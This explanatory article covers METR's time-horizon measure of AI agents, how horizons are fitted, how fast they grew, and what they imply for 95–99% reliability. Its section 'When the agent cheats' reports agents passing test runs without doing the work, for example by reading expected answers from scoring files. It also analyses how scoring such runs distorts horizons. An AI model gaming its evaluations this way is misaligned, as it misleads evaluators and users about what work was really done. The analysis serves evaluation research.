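# How long AI agents can work without error, and what that means for law and medicine

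## What does it mean to say that an AI agent can work for an hour without error?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes many actions in a row to finish a task. It uses a tool, reads the result, and acts again until it submits its work or exhausts its budget, whereas a chatbot replies to a question and stops. Since 2025, the most widely shared measure of how much an agent can do alone has been a length of time published by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. That length has grown from minutes to many hours within a few years. METR's figure is not the time for which an agent can work unsupervised or without a mistake, though people often read it that way.

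### Agents, scaffolds and runs

The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, turns some of its text into actions such as opening a file or running a command, passes back the results, and shortens the record of earlier steps when it gets too long for the model to take in. A test score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. When METR (2026) moved its tests to a new software framework in January, it compared five models in both frameworks. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored slightly but significantly higher in the old one, which METR attributed to their sensitivity to the scaffold, including the prompts.

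For example, someone might ask an agent to find every electricity bill in a year of email and put the dates and amounts into a spreadsheet. The scaffold lets the model search the mailbox, open attachments and write to the spreadsheet. The model searches for the supplier's name, gets eleven messages, opens each one and writes eleven rows. It then checks the rows against the months of the year, finds that one month is missing, searches again under the supplier's old name and adds the twelfth bill. Everything from the request to the finished spreadsheet is one run. If the person deletes the spreadsheet and asks again, that is a second run, and it may go differently because language models generally produce their text partly by chance.

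Suppose a careful person would need forty minutes for the bills, and the agent finished in five but made its first mistake, the search that missed a bill, after ten seconds. The task length, which is the time a skilled human needs for the task, is forty minutes. The running time, which is how long the agent works by the clock without a human stepping in, is five minutes. The time before the first mistake is ten seconds. Someone who says that this agent "worked for forty minutes" is giving the task length, which is the largest of the three numbers and the only one that describes the task rather than the agent.

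### What METR's number refers to

An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. METR keeps its measurements on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which states that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages.

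Other statistics report running time, sometimes alongside task length. OpenAI counts "agent workdays", each equal to eight hours of continuous work by an AI system. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the count rose from 0.5 to 5.7 per researcher per day. The higher figure is more than 45 hours of work, which is possible in one day only because researchers run several agents at once, and it doesn't measure how hard the tasks were. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also sorts agents' tasks by the hours of human work they would require, and estimates that agents succeed on 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours. Those hours measure task length, and the agents themselves may have run for twenty minutes or a whole night.

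A task also counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR considers a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. Its idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By the same reasoning, checking a thousand unrelated contracts for one clause is a short task, even if it would take a junior lawyer weeks.

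METR's scoring program checks the finished result and marks the run as a pass or a fail, so METR does not measure how long an agent works before its first mistake. An agent that writes faulty code, reads the error message and fixes the fault still passes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes its growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Pass-or-fail scoring also gives no credit to an agent that does most of a hard task but misses the threshold.

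### How METR gets from tasks to a horizon

The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues give examples of the range, measured by how long each task takes a human. Picking the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names takes three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Working out from examples how to convert a data file, then writing the program that does it, takes 56 minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

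Suppose there are five tasks, A to E. METR pays skilled people to attempt each one, drops the failed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish task C in 30 minutes and 2 hours, its length is the square root of 30 × 120, which is 60 minutes. An ordinary average would give 75. In episode 47 of the interview podcast AXRP, David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, explains that METR uses the geometric mean because some people take much longer than others, and one slow person should not dominate the estimate.

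The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, with the same instructions and tools that the humans had and a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. (The 2025 paper used eight runs.) METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cases in which the agent obtained the score without doing the work. Say that the results look like this:

| Task | Human time | Runs passed, of 6 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
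|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 6 | 93% |
| B | 15 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| C | 1 hour | 3 | 50% |
| D | 4 hours | 2 | 21% |
| E | 16 hours | 0 | 6% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for short tasks and sinks towards zero for long ones. METR (2026) set out the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions. It amounts to this, where p is the chance of success on a task of length t:

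p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A computer finds the values of h and β that make the passes and failures METR observed most probable. The formula gives one half when t equals h, whatever β is, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula in effect uses the logarithm of task length, so every doubling counts as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

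For the five invented tasks, the best fit is h = 60 minutes and β ≈ 0.98. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), or just under 15 minutes. The same thirty runs therefore give a horizon of an hour at a 50% success rate and about a quarter of an hour at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and around 15 minutes at 80%. METR's actual fit also groups similar tasks into families and gives less weight to each task in a large family.

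Estimates of an agent's time horizon are sensitive to the assumed shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about twelve hours, by recalculating as if the model had passed every run on tasks shorter than fifteen minutes. Although this record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The 50% horizon alone can therefore overstate the ability of an agent that is erratic on easy tasks.

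Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but elsewhere the assumption holds fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

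### Whose hour it is

The people METR times are contractors, skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computer environment as the agents, METR records their screens, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff timed the tasks that take under a minute. The contractors still fail fairly often. From roughly 460 attempts at the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of the original set, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 after discarding failures and attempts with other problems, such as forbidden help from AI tools.

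These people lack context, the things an experienced employee knows that the task description leaves out, such as how this code base fits together, what broke last time and what the organisation cares about. The time they spend learning these things counts towards the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect on a small set of real problems in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintain that software. At those ratios, a problem that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR therefore advises reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or a freelancer would need, and says that its task lengths likely overestimate the time an expert would need.

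Dropping the failed attempts has the opposite effect, because the length of a hard task is then based only on the people who completed it. Rein concedes on AXRP that the failures carry information about difficulty, but thinks METR would need many more people per task to use it. The low-context effect is probably larger, at least for work that depends on knowing a particular system.

METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and researchers estimated the rest. According to METR's March note, 80% of single human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Because these times are noisy, the longest are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*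 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds to the set more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Passing once and passing every time

A 50% horizon of two hours might mean that an agent has an even chance on each two-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and always fails the rest. METR's data fall between the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

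Researchers capture the difference with a measure that they write pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of the same task. For an agent that passes a given task in 90% of its runs:

- one run: pass^1 = 0.9
- eight runs: pass^8 = 0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

So an agent that looks dependable after one trial gets through eight without a failure less than half the time. If we assume for simplicity that GPT-5 has an even chance on the mixed third of tasks, its average pass^8 is about 33%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always solves. An agent with an even chance on every task would average 0.4%, though both agents would have the same 50% horizon. The difference matters greatly to someone who wants to delegate the same sort of job every week, because they can learn which jobs not to give the consistent agent.

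An hour of error-free work is a stricter standard than any horizon METR publishes. At its 50% horizon an agent fails half its runs, and at its 80% horizon it fails one in five. METR gives no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. The invented agent above has a one-hour horizon, but its curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute, shorter than any it attempted. Even a 99% horizon would count as successes all results that passed an automatic check, including those with a flaw that the check does not look for. It would also leave out mistakes that the agent made and repaired. Such a mistake usually does no harm on a test machine. But an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person, and then repairs the mistake by sending it to the right one, would pass any test that checked only whether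 the right person received the file.

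## How fast have the measured horizons grown?

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about five minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about twelve hours. By November 2026, the strongest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 80% horizons are far shorter, and they barely changed during 2025.

These numbers don't form one continuous series, because METR has changed its measurement three times. In January 2026 it replaced its original task set, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), with a larger one, TH1.1. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its calculations that had inflated recent horizons. On 20 November 2026 it published results from a harder set, TH2. Only rows with the same version are strictly comparable in this table:

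| Model | Date | Version | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.0 | 5 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | TH1.0 | 59 min | 15 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | TH1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | 12 h | just over 1 h |
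| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | about 16 h | about 4 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | TH2 | about a working week | – |

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, recorded the values for o3 and GPT-5 when METR published them, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* did the same for Opus 4.5. The twelve hours for Opus 4.6 appear in Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the roughly 16 hours for Mythos Preview in Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The last row is second-hand and rounded. It comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relays a report by the news site The Information.

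### The 80% horizon lagged, then jumped

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models, and concluded that the new model improved mainly on longer tasks.

METR's formula has only two unknowns, so a model's two horizons determine its whole curve, and we can calculate the success rate the curve implies at any task length. For GPT-5, the implied rate is 66% on one-hour tasks and 39% on four-hour tasks. For Opus 4.5, it is 71% and 53%. The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, but the implied failure rate on one-hour tasks fell from about 34% to 29%.

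METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% reliability as very similar, and expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend. That may be right over several years, but it described most of 2025 poorly. The 80% horizon then rose quickly in 2026, to a little over an hour for Opus 4.6 and several hours for Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes METR's chart as showing 4 hours for Mythos Preview, whereas other accounts give 3 hours and 6 minutes. The disagreement matters little, because the gap is about a third of a doubling, or some six weeks of progress at recent rates.

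At least one forecast put growth in the 80% horizon too early, and a sceptic may then have dismissed that forecast too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the leaders of the AI Futures Project, included a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's thread called the result strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon within the year. Opus 4.5 then reached only 27 minutes. But if Naam's reading is right, Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months after the forecast date, though METR measured it with a different task set.

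### Why the doubling time fell from seven months to under four

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the time the horizon takes to double. In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of seven months. By late 2026 the usual figure was about four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November report.

METR published the most useful evidence on this change in January, calculating the doubling time on both task sets from three different starting years. Brackets show METR's intervals, where it gave them.

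| Models released from | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time depends most on the starting year. On the original tasks, measured the same way, it falls from 196 days to 109 (3.6 months, the same as the November figure) if we count only models released since 2024. Most of the fall therefore comes from newer models improving faster than those released from 2019 to 2023. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results and works best where a computer can check them.

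The figure for 2019 onwards barely changes with the new task set, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which keep their TH1.0 values in both columns. METR noted that the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, as one would expect if growth has sped up.

The new tasks also shortened the doubling time, by about a fifth over the models released since 2023. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass without doing the work. The effect on the 50% horizons was uneven:

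| Model | TH1.0, minutes | TH1.1 before the correction, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

On the new tasks, the measured horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, which makes the trend line steeper. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. On the old tasks, its horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's, or 4.7 doublings at about 6.2 months each. On the new tasks, it was 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings at 4.9 months each. The models were the same, so this part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR acknowledges this. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of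 difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them, but considers the new set better on the whole. The new software framework contributed little to the change. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in the old framework and 119 in the new one.

The slope of the trend could also change easily because it is fitted to so few models. The TH1.1 trend uses 11 models that led the field at release, compared with 17 for TH1.0, and METR gave no interval for the figures since 2024. METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and by mid-2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

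### The correction of March 2026

The correction instead shortened the horizons measured for strong models. In its log of updates, METR describes the error as a "regularization mistake". Regularization is a penalty that statisticians add when they fit a curve, to keep its parameters small so that it doesn't fit noise. A penalty on steepness flattens the curve. A strong model passes most tasks and fails mainly the longest, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and too strong a penalty makes the 50% horizon too long.

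According to METR's March 2026 note, the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Comparing the 14.5-hour figure still found in older articles with a later model's corrected figure therefore understates the progress between the two models.

The correction changed the trend much less. Cutting a horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. On the January figures, there were about six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so losing a third of one would lengthen the estimated doubling time by around 5%, from 131 days to roughly 138. The correction therefore cannot explain the fall in doubling time from seven months to four, and makes that fall slightly smaller.

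### What the doubling time is good for

In April 2026, Lee extrapolated from a doubling time of six or seven months. He expected models to complete week-long tasks (40 hours of human work) some time in 2027 and month-long tasks (four such weeks) in 2028. If the November report is right, models reached week-long tasks in 2026. Month-long tasks are two doublings further, which would take about seven months at the November rate or 14 months at the old one. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach them in April 2027 or November 2027.

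Extrapolating also assumes that growth stays exponential. In its 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential trend with a linear one and a hyperbolic one, which rises ever more steeply, and the exponential fitted models from 2019 to early 2025 much better. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped trend, which eventually levels off, because it sees no evidence of a slowdown. The early part of such a trend looks exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but they don't rule one out. Growth has also sped up since 2024, which suggests that no single exponential describes the whole period.

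### How the measurement failed near the top

To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model passed every run of every task, the best-fitting curve would have no finite horizon, because moving the 50% point further out would always fit the results slightly better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the hardest take about 30 hours.

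The first sign of strain in METR's measurements was the width of the confidence intervals. METR calculates these by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve to each sample. Some samples happen to leave out most of the tasks that the model failed, and these produce very long horizons. On TH1.0, the upper end for Opus 4.5 was over 21 hours, 4.4 times the estimate, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. TH1.1 added more long tasks, which cut the ratio to 2.3. Three weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6, with an interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than five times the estimate.

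Joel Becker of METR told Lee that with one task added or removed, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 might have been 8 or 20 hours instead of 14.5, the figure before the correction. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

This uncertainty strongly affects the estimated growth rate. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and GPT-6 Astra had one of 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled about every four months. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5 hours, the doubling time was two and a third months. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 66 hours, Astra's was shorter. A comparison of two recent models is therefore a poor guide to the growth rate. The long-run trend is much better established, because errors in the estimates for single models partly cancel out over several years.

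When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 16-hour result for Mythos Preview therefore reflects the limit of what TH1.1 could measure as much as the model's ability.

### When the agent cheats

When METR's reviewers find that an agent cheated on a run, for example by reading the expected answer from a file the scoring program uses, they must decide how to score it. When there are few long tasks, that decision can affect the measured horizon more than anything else.

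Take the five invented tasks from the previous section again, this time with a stronger agent. Of six runs on each task, it passes all six at 4 minutes, all six at 15 minutes, five at an hour and four at 4 hours. On the 16-hour task it passes two runs honestly, fails two and cheats in two. Fitting the curve gives three quite different answers:

| Treatment of the two cheating runs | 50% horizon |
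|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 7.6 hours |
| Leave them out | 11 hours |
| Count them as passes | 25 hours |

The other 28 runs are identical in each case. The last answer is also longer than the longest task, so it is an extrapolation.

Each way of scoring a run in which the agent cheated has a flaw. Counting the run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the run out assumes that agents cheat equally often on tasks they can and cannot do, but an agent that is stuck has more reason to cheat. Counting the run as a pass credits the agent with work it didn't do. For a person deciding what to delegate, counting it as a failure is the most useful, since they can't use a result obtained by cheating even if the agent could have done the task honestly.

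In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would.

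### A harder set of tasks

The obvious remedy, adding longer tasks, is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also have to pay for failed attempts. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

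METR's November report covers models that are open to the public, and Kinniment and colleagues write in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the lengths of the much longer tasks in the new set are estimates. Independent errors on many tasks would partly cancel out, but if METR's estimators consistently overstate how long week-long projects take, every horizon near the top will be too long by the same factor. If they overstate by a factor of two, a real horizon of 20 hours would be reported as a 40-hour working week, a difference equal to 3.6 months of progress at the reported rate. Faisal reports that the exponential trend holds on the new tasks, but the working-week horizon is less certain than the 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR measured on tasks that it had mostly timed with real people.

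Some forecasters estimate horizons without testing models on long tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied a similar conversion to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His figure is close to METR's working week, but it isn't an independent measurement of week-long work. The conversion was based on models with much shorter horizons, and Todd had to assume it still holds for the newest ones.

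## How long can an agent work at 95% or 99% reliability?

Nobody has measured this, so the available figures are extrapolations. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at about 16 hours. For that model, the type of curve METR uses gives task lengths of about half an hour at 95% reliability and about four minutes at 99%. Another curve that fits METR's data roughly as well gives 22 minutes at 95% and two minutes at 99%. These figures describe the length of the tasks, not how long the agent runs. A few failures on easy tasks can change the 99% figure more than tenfold, and researchers still disagree about which curve to use.

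### Why METR stops at 80%

To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more short tasks, and even a few broken ones would distort the result. Simple arithmetic shows how serious both obstacles are.

To be 95% confident that an agent fails fewer than one in a hundred tasks of a certain length, a tester would need to see it pass 299 in a row. An agent that fails exactly one in a hundred would do that just under 5% of the time. Repeating a few tasks many times would not be enough, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, the runs either all passed or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right odds. Measuring 99% reliability at a single length would therefore take more tasks than the 228 in METR's whole January 2026 set. The tasks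 that Kinniment and colleagues added in November are far longer than the old ones, so they do little to help measure the short end of the curve, where the 99% point lies.

If the scoring program for one task in a hundred rejects correct answers, an agent that should pass half the tasks will pass 49.5%, a difference nobody notices, but one that should pass every task cannot score above 99%.

Real failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. If we put Claude Opus 4.6's published horizons into METR's formula, its 99% horizon is about 15 seconds. METR also recalculated the horizons, counting every run on tasks under fifteen minutes as a pass. With the recalculated horizons, the 99% horizon is about four minutes.

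### Three curves through the same data

Researchers have fitted three curves to METR's results, one of them METR's own. In each formula below, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.

The simplest curve assumes a constant failure rate. Here the failure rate means the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of the task, given that it has not failed so far. Statisticians call this the hazard. If it never changes, the chance of success halves every time the task grows by a fixed length h, just as a radioactive sample halves over a fixed time:

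p = 2^(−t/h)

The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and κ (kappa) determines whether the failure rate rises or falls over time. The rate rises if κ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, as the risk of death does after infancy. If κ is exactly 1, the rate is constant.

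METR's curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, is the one from the first section:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relates METR's curve to the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which a player of strength a beats a player of strength d with probability a/(a + d). Replacing a with the agent's horizon h and d with the task's length t gives METR's curve with β equal to 1. On this view, a longer task is like a stronger chess opponent, whereas the constant-rate curve treats it as having more chances for error.

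Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, the values that some accounts give for Mythos Preview. The 99% horizons come out like this:

- Constant rate: this curve has only one unknown, so it can match only one of the two horizons. Matching the 50% one gives t = 16 hours × log2(1/0.99), which is about 14 minutes.
- Log-logistic: at 80%, (3.1/16)^β must equal 1/4, so β ≈ 0.84. At 99%, (t/16)^β must equal 1/99, so t is about 4 minutes.
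- Weibull: the two horizons give κ ≈ 0.69 and s ≈ 27 hours. At 99%, (t/27)^κ must equal −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so t is about 2 minutes.

| Success rate | Constant rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 95% | 1 h 11 min | 29 min | 22 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |

Everything below the 80% row is an extrapolation. Assuming a constant error rate gives more than five hours at 80% reliability, but the measured time is 3.1 hours, so the 14 minutes it gives for 99% is almost certainly too long.

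The other two columns depend heavily on the 80% horizon. If that horizon is four hours, as Naam reads METR's chart, instead of 3.1, the 99% horizon more than doubles, to nearly 10 minutes on the log-logistic curve and over 5 minutes on the Weibull.

All three curves also rise to 100% as task length shrinks to zero, so they give every agent a 99% horizon, even one that has none. An agent that misreads one request in fifty, however short the request, never reaches 99% at any task length. Gus Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data in January, criticizes the log-logistic curve for forcing errors on easy tasks to vanish, when even the best systems keep some baseline of random error.

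### Does an agent have a half-life?

The constant-rate curve comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. He drew exponential curves over the success rates that Kwa and colleagues had published for six agents. Judged by eye, his curves fitted about as well as METR's, better for some agents and worse for others, and they used one unknown where METR's formula has two. He did not run a formal comparison, and said that someone should. If he was right, an agent's half-life alone would describe its performance at every task length.

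It follows that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a one in four chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Ord thought the most likely mechanism was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

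Human success rates did not fit a constant failure rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than a fifth of the time on tasks of twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would give a 0.4% success rate. Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, while his own rule squares it, so the gap is wider than he reported. He suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier failures, but warned that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

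Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the same data and found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for humans. On his reading, an agent that has survived the first part of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next, and this effect is much stronger in people. Stronger models had a lower failure rate overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. He draws a contrast with Peto's paradox in biology. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person but does not get a thousand times as much cancer, probably because large animals evolved better ways to suppress errors. Larger models did not seem to have made a similar improvement.

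On 4 February 2026, Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because κ came out significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with two unknowns always fits at least as well as its one-unknown special case. He now thinks agents do better than a constant rate predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which puts the 99% horizon below a seventieth of the 50% horizon. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% one, as a κ closer to that of humans would produce, yet its fitted κ was similar to that of other agents. He guessed that the data for any one model were too noisy.

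Hamilton's fits did not establish whether the Weibull curve or METR's log-logistic curve is better. Each fitted better for seven models, and the log-logistic fitted slightly better overall. The curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range but differ at the ends. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart where agents fail about one task in ten thousand would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

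Ord gives the Weibull 99% horizon as a twentieth of the log-logistic one, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". In the worked example above, the gap is only a factor of two because both curves pass through the same 80% point. Curves fitted separately to all the runs can differ at that point. The Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 has an 80% horizon that is 15% of its 50% horizon, while the figure for the log-logistic curve with β at 1.1 is 28%. At 99%, the two horizons differ 18-fold. Much of Ord's uncertainty is therefore already present at 80%, a level that METR can test.

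Before considering the data, Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible. But the human figures are a reason not to take it literally for very short tasks. With a κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, a person's 99% horizon would be 0.06 seconds, which is shorter than any real task.

### What a second run of the same task reveals

Hamilton and Ord treated κ as describing how failure develops within a task. But METR runs each agent on many tasks of different lengths, and never on both the first hour of an eight-hour task and the whole task. A curve drawn across different tasks therefore reflects both how failure develops within a task and how tasks differ from one another.

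Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks, the hard ones, and 16 hours on the other half, the easy ones. Within every task the failure rate is constant. The agent passes 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If we read these pass rates as the history of a single task, the agent would seem to have a 27% chance of failing in the first hour, 20% in the second and 4.5% in the ninth. It appears to get safer as it works only because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

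Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved the footnote's claim in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks whose failure rates are constant but differ from task to task, or equally from tasks in which the rate rises. β is 1 or less if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and in the worked example it is 19%. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve.

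Repeated runs can show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant, rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If it rises, passing twice is easier, because the second hour of a long task is riskier than a fresh first hour. If it falls, passing twice is harder. To tell which is happening, we can plot the chances of passing once and of passing twice against task length, then divide the length at which the first curve reaches a given success rate by the length at which the second does. A ratio of 2 means a constant rate, less than 2 a rising one and more than 2 a falling one.

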